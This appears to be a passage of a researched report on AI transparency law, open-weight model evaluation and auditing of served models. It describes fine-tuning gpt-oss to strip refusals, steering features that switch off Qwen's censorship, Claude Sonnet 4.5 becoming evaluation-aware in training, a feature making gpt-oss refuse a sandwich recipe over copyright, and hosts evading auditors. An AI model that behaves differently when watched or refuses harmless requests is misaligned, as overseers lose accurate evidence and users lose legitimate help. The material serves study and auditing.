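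The bill to create a federal standard would stop states from imposing new duties of their own on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of this restriction. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

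None of this is law yet. The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23rd, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

### Open-weight models under the American laws

SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models, and neither do the reporting rules in the FRONTIER Act. Both laws treat letting others copy or modify a model as deploying it. The FRONTIER Act also lists releasing weights as an example of a change that can require a new transparency report. The duty to protect weights from theft applies only to weights that aren't public.

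In practice, the thresholds exclude many open-weight models anyway. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each weight the model uses, for each token of data. DeepSeek-V4 uses about 49 billion weights per token, and DeepSeek trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (49 \times 10^{9}) \times (32 \times 10^{12}) \approx 9.4 \times 10^{24}$$

This estimate is just below the EU's threshold and less than a tenth of the American one. It leaves out later training and some of the extra work of processing long documents. Including these could put DeepSeek-V4 over the EU threshold, but probably not the American one. If it passed the EU threshold, it would lose any open-source exemption. DeepSeek therefore seems to avoid the American duties for this model because it used relatively little compute to train it, and would avoid them even if it had not released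 the weights.

This gap is likely to grow as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power. The FRONTIER Act would allow the Under Secretary to raise the thresholds but not lower them.

Some duties are also less effective once the weights are public. The developer may never hear about incidents involving other people's copies, and a government order to stop distributing the model wouldn't affect copies people already have.

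### How the Transparency Index scores companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies disclose, whether or not the law requires it. Its 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point, cover how a company built its model, the model itself, and how people use it. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that, for the third edition in December 2025, seven companies submitted reports on their flagship models and the researchers prepared reports for the other six companies.

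*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) gave companies an average score of 41, down from 58 in the previous edition. The drop exaggerates the decline in transparency, because the 2025 edition also makes several indicators harder and adds four companies, including DeepSeek and Midjourney. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and how that use affects society. Ten of the thirteen companies published none of the main figures on their environmental impact.

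From the scores Wan and colleagues report, the five companies with open-weight flagship models average about 50, and the eight with closed ones about 35. IBM accounts for much of the difference, and without it the open-weight average falls to 39. Mistral counts as closed because its flagship, Mistral Medium 3, was closed, although the company has released the weights of other models.

The index gives points for disclosure rather than good conduct. A company can earn the point on how it treats the people who label its data by admitting that it doesn't know, and the point on payments for licensed data by saying that its contracts forbid disclosure. A high score therefore means that outsiders have more to examine, which may include bad practices.

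### Reading the disclosures for two models

Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic's answer on each indicator and the reason for its score. It covers Claude 4, a closed model from 2025. Claude 4 earned three of the first eighteen points, which are all about training data. The table compares Anthropic's disclosures about Claude with DeepSeek's about DeepSeek-V4. The table's risk entry for Claude is about Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model.

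| Field | DeepSeek-V4 (open-weight) | Claude (closed) |
|---|---|---|
| Size and architecture | 1.6 trillion weights in 61 layers | Not published |
| Training settings | Learning rates, batch sizes and optimiser settings | Not published |
| Amount of data | More than 32 trillion tokens | Withheld as proprietary |
| Contents of the data | Broad categories such as mathematics, code and web pages | Sources such as web pages, licensed data, contractors' work and users' chats, without proportions |
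| Catastrophic risk | Outsiders can test the weights | Risk report on Opus 4.6 argues that one kind of risk is very low |

An engineer learns much more from DeepSeek than from Anthropic, because DeepSeek describes its model in enough detail for others to try to build something similar. Neither company discloses enough for a novelist to find out whether a model was trained on her books. Anthropic's disclosures are quite useful to people who run websites, because the company names its web crawler, the program that collects pages, and explains how to keep it away. Anthropic also tells users how to keep their conversations out of training.

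Some of the zeros are for incomplete answers. Anthropic wrote that it used several cleaning methods "including deduplication and classification" (removing repeated text and sorting documents). The researchers gave no point because the word "including" left it unclear whether Anthropic used other methods. Without this rule, a company could get the point by naming two harmless methods and leaving out one that people might object to.

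The table doesn't prove that either company told the truth. Anyone can download DeepSeek-V4's weights and count them, but outsiders would need other methods to check what either company says about its training data.

### METR's test of a risk report

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6, and any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR, which had received the report and some non-public material from Anthropic, published a review of this argument in May 2026.

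Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

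METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The mistake suggests that nobody checked the summary carefully, but it barely changes the result. Suppose a company surveys 16 people chosen at random and all of them say that the model can't replace a researcher. The company can then be 95% confident that no more than 17% of its staff would disagree. If one of the 16 never answered, that limit rises to 18%. The small sample is a bigger problem, because the limit is 17% even when everyone answers. A larger survey would lower it, but wouldn't help if most people's judgement was wrong.

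METR's more serious objection was to the argument itself. Anthropic had considered whether the model could fully automate research, but not the possible danger of AI greatly speeding up research that people still directed. METR's November assessment seems to strengthen this objection. It estimated that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, even though human researchers were still involved.

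METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because by then it had tested the model itself and there were no public reports of anyone using it to automate a key field. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. The lack of reports is stronger evidence than it would be if only Anthropic's staff could use the model, because customers had been using it for months. So Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its published argument didn't support it. The same argument about a more capable model would have looked just as convincing, but the conclusion might have been wrong.

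The review also led to changes. METR recommended larger surveys with more precise answers, and other evidence that could give earlier warning. It expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published its original review alongside an updated one so readers could see what had changed. A careful reader without inside access could have spotted the gap in the argument, but few people read risk reports that closely.

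### The unpublished US testing framework

The US government has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain powerful AI models before their release, but it has kept the contents from the public. The framework stems from an order President Trump issued in June 2026. Officials finished it by August 1st and previewed it to selected technology companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites reporting by the news outlet Semafor that smaller and open-source developers were mostly not invited.

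More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the secret US framework for evaluating AI. They argued that secrecy helps the largest companies, which know what the government will look for, while their competitors have to guess. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the records and then sued for them. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the 132 pages the non-profit received in September as almost entirely redacted, revealing little more than the names of two officials involved.

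There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Developers could train their models on published test questions, and detailed instructions for testing attacks on a power grid could help real attackers. Companies may also share more about a model's weaknesses if they know competitors won't see the information.

But these reasons apply to test questions, results and company secrets. They don't explain why the public can't know which models the government reviews, what dangers it looks for, how long reviews take or what happens when a model does badly. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer on the case, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that secret criteria invite corruption, abuse and mistakes that outsiders could have caught. Without the criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the government treats a company harshly because its model is dangerous or because its executives have annoyed the president.

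The worry about political influence grew in November, when an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), said that officials at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This doesn't show that anyone changed a test result, but the public would have trouble finding out if someone did.

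Leaving out open-source developers is particularly odd. They can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights, so they have the most to gain from knowing before release what the government will test.

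## What published weights reveal

If a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can check parts of the developer's own account of the model. In summer 2026 the Commerce Department's CAISSI, then called CAISI, did this with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the weights and ran them on their own servers. Z.ai therefore couldn't see the test questions, add a filter or change the model during testing.

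CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests, one in science and one in mathematics. It used a version of the model quantised to 8 bits per weight, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers. On other mathematics tests, scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt that Z.ai recommends.

Anyone who downloads a model also gets white-box access to it without needing the developer's permission, and can compare its internals with those of another version.

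### Model diffing, step by step

Model diffing means comparing the internals of two models to find out how they differ. In the simplest case, one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tried to work out what a model had learned in fine-tuning without looking at the training data. Their method has five steps:

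1. Run the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through both models.
2. Record the activations $h$ in the middle layer for each of the first five tokens, subtract the earlier model's from the later model's, and average over all the texts $x$. For the token in position $j$, this gives

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{x}\left(h_j^{\text{after}}(x) - h_j^{\text{before}}(x)\right)$$

3. Insert this average difference into a prompt that makes the model repeat whatever it is given, and read off the words it considers most likely.
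4. Add a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated requests.
5. Give the results to an AI agent, which guesses what the fine-tuning was about and can test its guesses by sending up to five prompts to both models.

Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one text and leaves the change that fine-tuning made across all texts. One model had learned to give risky financial advice. In the third step, its average difference produced words such as "stocks" and "investments", although the web text had nothing to do with finance. In the fourth step, when the researchers asked the model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks.

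Minder and colleagues tried this on 33 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The agent with the diffing results identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with them, even with 50 prompts. The relative difference was larger for details, where the agent with the diffing results got a high grade on 30% of the models and the chat-only agent on 1%.

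But each of these models had been fine-tuned on one narrow subject. The researchers found few or no traces of the broad training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Traces of narrow training also faded when the researchers mixed unrelated web text into the training data. With equal amounts of narrow data and web text, the agents' average grade was never above 2 out of 5. A developer could therefore hide narrow training from this method quite easily, although the model sometimes learned the intended material less well.

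Subtracting one model's weights from another's doesn't work when the models have different architectures, because their weights don't correspond. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, instead trained a program to break both models' activations into a common list of features. They reserved 5% of the list for each model so that the program would look for features unique to that model.

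Researchers comparing Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B found a feature in Qwen that controls how closely it follows the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. It wrote propaganda when the researchers turned the feature up and gave a more truthful answer when they turned it down. In another comparison, they unexpectedly found a feature in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that makes it refuse requests for copyrighted text. When they turned this feature up, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright.

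### Why the evidence is partial

An engineer can read a conventional program's source code and find the line that blocks a request. Bateman, Baer and colleagues point out in *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (2024) that nobody can yet analyse AI models this fully, even with the weights and extensive documentation. A model's weights contain everything it uses to calculate its answers, but most of those numbers have no known meaning on their own.

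Jiralerspong and Bricken studied only activations from the models' middle layers, and their features accounted for about 82% of the variation in them. Most of the features that seemed to belong to one model didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers had to pick out promising ones and test them. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five training runs, but some narrower features, about subjects such as Taiwan, appeared in only two or three.

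If changing a feature reliably changes a model's behaviour, the feature probably matters. Failing to find a feature is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, since the model may represent the same thing in a way the method can't detect. Jiralerspong and Bricken can't tell whether Alibaba deliberately trained Qwen to follow the party's positions or whether Qwen picked them up from its data.

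### Government tests of open-weight models

Government evaluators have mostly used downloaded weights to run standard tests under their own control. The table gives some of CAISI's scores, in per cent, for GLM-5.2 and three other models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: science questions (public) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing software (public) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
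| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language (private) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench: attacking known flaws in Chrome's code (public) | 21.4 | No score | 38.1 | 40.7 |

GLM-5.2 matches Claude Opus 4.8 on the science questions but is far behind on PortBench, whose tasks CAISI keeps private. Some of the public questions may have been in GLM-5.2's training data, though PortBench is also harder. CAISI found the model significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on a private software test, although Z.ai had rated its coding ability between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

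To compare models over time, CAISI gives each model an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $d$, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-d)}}$$

It then finds the values that best fit all the results and puts them on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher should solve it about 91% of the time. GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, a closed model released about six months earlier. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a somewhat longer lag for DeepSeek's model. CAISI had earlier found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

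The UK AI Security Institute tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and longer attacks on simulated company networks. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and on the networks, about as well as those released nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. A long attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it matched. But the institute warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

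In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, before its weights were public. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the results are limited evidence of how the models would perform against a well-protected company.

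The agencies gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% in CAISI's report two weeks earlier, presumably because the set-up had changed. A difference of two or three points between models in separate reports may therefore mean very little.

These tests probably underestimate what a determined attacker could do with the models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but CAISI didn't test a copy with its refusal training removed. UK AISI made no special effort to improve the models' performance. Neither agency reported fine-tuning GLM-5.2 to measure its full ability, although the published weights made that possible.

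### The worst-case estimate for gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to estimate the worst-case risks of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, before releasing them in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing power, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch.

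Researchers first rewarded a model for answering harmful requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and another on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

On a test about creating biological weapons, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version beat OpenAI's estimate of an expert's score, so testing only the released model would have been badly misleading. But the fine-tuned model did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. The hacking training made little difference, and no version could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

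OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of danger. It concluded that gpt-oss was too, and that releasing it would add little to the risk from existing open-weight models. The comparison leaned toward overstating the added risk, because OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned the existing models for harm. But Wallace and colleagues used small datasets and simple tools, so someone else might make gpt-oss more dangerous than they did. They also acknowledge that if each release is compared only to the last, a series of small increases could eventually produce a very dangerous model.

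METR (2025) reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI initially gave the reviewers a draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini, a closed model on which OpenAI had tried the method. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and OpenAI didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

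METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it adopted nine. METR considered six of the 17 urgent and thinks OpenAI carried out five of those. For example, OpenAI added laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes to the training data, which made the training more like the test on which gpt-oss was weakest. The remaining urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for the "High" level. OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance but didn't tell METR what they were. Readers can see that gpt-oss usually scored below o3, but without the thresholds they can't check OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below "High".

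Because the weights are public, other researchers can fine-tune gpt-oss and test OpenAI's conclusion without the company's permission. They would have to develop much of the training method themselves, since OpenAI described its own only in general terms and kept the dangerous versions private.

### What the weights leave unknown

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the training data contained trillions of tokens, mostly about science, coding and general knowledge, and that the company filtered out hazardous biology. The UK AI Security Institute, which studied filtering with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, reports that it can be more than ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as safeguards added after training. Yet Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had seen roughly twice as much biology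 data. Outsiders can't tell from the weights whether OpenAI's filter missed important documents or whether the model got its ability from harmless ones. They would need the filter or the data, which only fully open releases provide.

The same problem arises with data generated by other models. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suspect that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond to Axios. Tests of whether one model derives from another can provide evidence of such training.

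Most releases also leave out discarded checkpoints. Jiralerspong and Bricken mention that Anthropic used model diffing to follow how Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model, became aware of evaluations during training. Outsiders couldn't have done this with the finished weights alone.

Weights also do not reveal how the developer and its partners have used a model. In August 2026, for example, Z.ai gave selected partners early access to its next model, GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find security flaws.

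Safeguards and system prompts vary from host to host. OpenAI calls its document on gpt-oss a model card, not a system card, because other people will build the systems and decide how to protect them. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the model on Moonshot's own service, which had a filter, and on an outside host, which did not. The model's reasoning was on only in the Moonshot test, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the filter. But both tests are closer to what customers get than a test on the evaluator's own server.

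### Why evaluation has to come before release

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its filters or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can take these steps only on its own service, not on other people's copies. If someone fine-tunes a downloaded model and runs it privately, any earlier tests were done on a different model from the one that person now uses. UK AISI notes that halting downloads can still slow the spread of a dangerous model, and that a developer can attract users away from it by offering a safer replacement.

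Outsiders may learn about misuse only when someone investigates an attack. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions that researchers at the company Dream found attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. Z.ai acknowledges that it can't control how people modify or use GLM-5.3 once the weights are public. It delayed their release by two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. That is about half the minimum time that Charnock and colleagues recommend for an outside evaluation.

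To test an open-weight model before its release, an evaluator needs access from the developer, just as with a closed model. UK AISI and CAISI could run only a selection of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. They published their results four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot later released the weights. The White House was reportedly preparing to include open-weight models in its voluntary pre-release testing, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026).

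### Who examines the models

Supporters of open release argue that more people will find a model's faults if nobody needs permission to look. For example, the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep had tested GLM-5.2 within about nine days, and both governments had done so within about a month. Openness can also help people investigate other models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to study an attack on it by OpenAI's agents because safeguards prevented leading American models from helping.

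But GLM-5.2 attracted this attention because it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. UK AISI chose the two models in its study because they might have been the best at hacking. Less capable models and altered copies get much less scrutiny, even though some people build small models specifically to cause harm. Bateman and colleagues called these a "known but neglected problem" in 2024. Examining a large model also requires expensive hardware and specialist skills.

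METR's list of updates suggests that public weights alone don't make a model a priority for review. Of the ten entries between October 2025 and early November 2026 that reviewed or tested a particular company's models, monitoring or risk reports, nine concerned Anthropic's or OpenAI's closed models and one, the gpt-oss review, concerned an open-weight model. The list is incomplete, since METR has also evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models. METR has good reason to concentrate on the most capable models, which are closed, but that leaves fewer people to examine other models.

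Government attention can also disappear. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still assigns the renamed centre to check foreign models for backdoors and other hidden behaviour. But the centre has stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Congress began asking why in August. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

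## Checking which model is being served or reused

An evaluator's results apply to one set of weights in one configuration, but the company may later compress those weights, update them, or answer some requests with a cheaper model. A bug can have similar effects. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes one in Anthropic's serving software that stopped its models from choosing the most likely tokens. Anthropic didn't notice for weeks, although some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. Anyone can also download an open-weight model, train it a little further, and publish the result under a new name.

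An outsider may therefore want to know whether a file is the one the evaluator tested, whether an online service is running that file, and whether a supposedly new model was made from an older one. These questions need different tests.

### Signed files

A user can compare a download's hash with the published one, but someone who replaces the weights on a website can often replace the hash beside them too. A digital signature prevents this because the developer creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

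The Open Source Security Foundation's OpenSSF Model Signing project provides software for signing models of any size or format. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the software first writes a manifest, which lists every file in the release with its hash. The developer then signs the manifest, so one signature covers the weights, the tokenizer and the settings.

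Developers can sign models with their own keys or with Sigstore, a service that saves them from guarding a key for years. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the developer proves its identity through an existing login and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log. A company can watch this log for models that a rogue employee has signed in its name, and anyone can search it for signatures on malicious models (Google, 2025).

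A valid signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. To show which file they tested, evaluators need to give its hash in their report. But even one step of fine-tuning changes the hash completely, so a hash can't reveal that one model was made from another. Someone who fine-tunes another company's model can sign the result as their own work, and the signature will be valid.

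Signing also covers only stored files. Sharif notes in a draft standard submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that no production system signs each answer in a way that ties it to a particular model version. Customers of an online service therefore have to infer from the answers which model produced them.

### Comparing a service's answers with a trusted copy's

Two identical copies of a model usually give different answers to the same prompt, because the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore uses a two-sample test, a standard way to decide whether two sets of data come from the same source. The auditor sends the same prompts several times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test can reject, is that both give each possible answer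 with the same probability.

To compare two answers to the same prompt, Gao and colleagues count the positions $k$ at which they have the same token. They then calculate

$$D = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

where $\bar{k}_{PP}$ is the average over pairs of answers from the trusted copy, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ the average over pairs from the service, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ the average over mixed pairs. If both run the same model, mixed pairs should agree as often as the others, and $D$ should be close to zero.

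Suppose the prompt is "Today the sky is". The trusted copy returns "blue and clear" and "blue and bright", which match in two positions. The service returns "grey and wet" and "grey and cold", which also match in two. Any pair with one output from each source matches only on "and", so $D = 2 + 2 - 2 \times 1 = 2$.

To find out whether 2 is surprisingly large, the auditor can shuffle the four answers into two new pairs and recalculate $D$. There are only three ways to pair them, and the other two both give $-1$. The real pairing gives the highest value, but that would happen by chance one time in three. This probability is the p-value. An auditor would normally want it below 0.05 or 0.01 before accusing anyone, which takes many more answers.

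Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts made from fragments of Wikipedia, with about ten answers to each. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power (chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4% for models that had been quantised or watermarked, which means altered so that their text carries a hidden statistical pattern. The test could usually detect fine-tuning after only 42 training steps, even when the training data were code and the test prompts were not.

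They then tested 31 commercial endpoints through which nine companies offered versions of Meta's Llama in summer 2024. Eleven differed detectably from the weights Meta had published. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, while Azure's, Deepinfra's and Together's all passed. One of Perplexity's differed from the real Llama 3 8B about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. No audit cost more than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together, but the test and data are public, so others can check the method.

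A failed test shows that the answers differ but doesn't identify the cause, which may be an innocent mistake in the host's settings. A pass doesn't rule out a change, because the auditor has tried only a few prompts and may have too few answers to detect a small one.

### Hosts that replace only some of the answers

A host that wants to save money without getting caught could send one request in ten to a cheaper model. Most answers would still come from the advertised model, so the average difference would be small. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for this kind of substitution. Detection is harder because honest hosts also use different randomness settings, repetition penalties and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. When *API-TAIL* adjusted a rival method, Model Equality Testing, to tolerate these differences, it had no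 power to detect 10% substitution with 200 requests. Model Equality Testing may be capable of better results, since this version was adapted by a competitor and tested on short answers.

API-TAIL looks for individual answers that the claimed model would have been unlikely to write. The auditor runs each answer through a local copy of the model and calculates

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

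Here $s_t$ measures how improbable token $t$ is under the model, and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of $s_t$ when the token is sampled from the model. The auditor first adjusts the temperature, which controls randomness, until the batch's scores are centred on zero. This removes most of the effect of an honest host's settings, which tend to shift all the answers together. The auditor then counts the answers with $z$ above 3 and compares the count with the highest expected from a range of honest configurations.

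The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the advertised model. When a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It almost always caught substitutes from another developer. It was much worse at catching the previous release of the same model, which it detected only 33% of the time in short answers from one host and never in longer answers from the developer's own platform. The researchers mixed in the substituted answers, so these figures don't measure how common substitution is in practice. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one chip.

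### Recomputing the answers

An auditor with the weights can also check the calculation itself by feeding a prompt and its answer back through the model. This is faster than generating the answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

Checking a model's outputs is difficult because two machines correctly running the same model can produce different results. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them matters. On a machine that keeps three digits, $(100 + 0.4) + 0.4$ gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding, but $100 + (0.4 + 0.4)$ gives 101. Chips add numbers in different orders depending on their design and on how many other requests they are handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model received the same prompt 1,000 times, always chose its most likely token, and still produced 80 different answers. *Accelerating the Mitigation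 of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites another in which changing the hardware or batch size altered a model's score on a mathematics test by up to 9%.

Engineers can fix the order of the additions, but the same paper reports that this slows the main calculations by about 20%, and the results still differ between types of chip. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the scheduler and the stored results of earlier tokens must behave consistently. Even then, *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) notes that two programs can each give perfectly repeatable results that differ from the other's. Auditors therefore have to allow for some difference.

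#### Fingerprints of activations

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the host saves a fingerprint while it generates an answer. Once every 32 tokens, it records the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer, since rounding affects large numbers least. It compresses them into 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space all the activations would need. The auditor recomputes the activations and compares them with the fingerprint.

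Computers store each of these numbers as an exponent and leading digits, as in scientific notation. The auditor rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the leading digits differ too much. Honest runs on different chips and software never had more than 28 mismatched exponents, while a hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67. The tests also covered substituted models and reduced precision, and TOPLOC made no errors in any of them. It added about a quarter of a millisecond per token.

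Ong and colleagues are less confident about detecting 8-bit quantisation or a very light fine-tune. Any tolerance for rounding errors also gives a dishonest host some room to cheat. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which studies a related method for closed models, found that errors in the common 16-bit format were too large for firm guarantees and that attackers could exploit them.

A host could also write the answer with a small model and then run the large one over the finished text to make the fingerprint. TOPLOC would accept this because it checks only that the large model processed the text.

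#### Checking the choice of tokens

Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by checking how the host chose each token. Many hosts take the model's score for every possible token, add random noise, and pick the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a starting number that always produces the same sequence. An auditor who knows the seed can add the same noise and should nearly always get the same token.

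If the auditor's highest total is 5.2 for "blue" and the host chose "grey", with a total of 5.1, rounding could explain the difference. Rounding is unlikely to explain the choice if the total for "grey" is only 2.0. The auditor averages these differences over many tokens. In the researchers' tests, honest machines usually agreed on more than 98% of tokens.

The table gives the AUROC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models they tested, where honest runs on different hardware varied the most.

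| Change by the host | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights quantised to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored results of earlier tokens quantised to 8 bits | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

When the auditor used the same hardware and software as the host, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature change. A second version of the method compares compressed activations and can detect 4-bit quantisation from two tokens. However, it requires the host to record and send the activations.

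Most hosts don't let customers synchronise seeds in this way, but the auditor doesn't need a seed at a temperature of zero, because the host adds no noise. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this setting to test five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to the full-precision model's, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation format and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. DeepInfra had passed Gao and colleagues' test in 2024, so either its service had changed or recomputation detected something that the earlier test missed.

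### Hosts that treat auditors differently

All of these tests can fail if a host recognises the auditor and gives it better service than other customers. Requests that few ordinary customers make, such as setting the temperature to zero or sending the same fragment of Wikipedia ten times, can reveal the auditor. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends prompts that look like normal traffic. API-TAIL is easier to disguise because it needs only one answer per prompt and can use real conversations.

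It would be better still to check answers that real customers have already received, because the host would have to produce each one before knowing whether anyone would check it. Suppose a host substitutes 10% of its answers and customers check 50 at random. If the check always recognises a substitute, the host's chance of escaping detection is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. For recomputation, the host would have to publish its method of choosing tokens and let customers set the seed. Karvonen and colleagues want hosts to adopt a common method, which would place little burden on them because choosing tokens is a small part of the work.

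### Whether one model came from another

A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model and hides the model's origin may be breaking the model's licence. The origin also matters to users because faults that an audit found in the original may still be in the copy.

#### Tests on the weights

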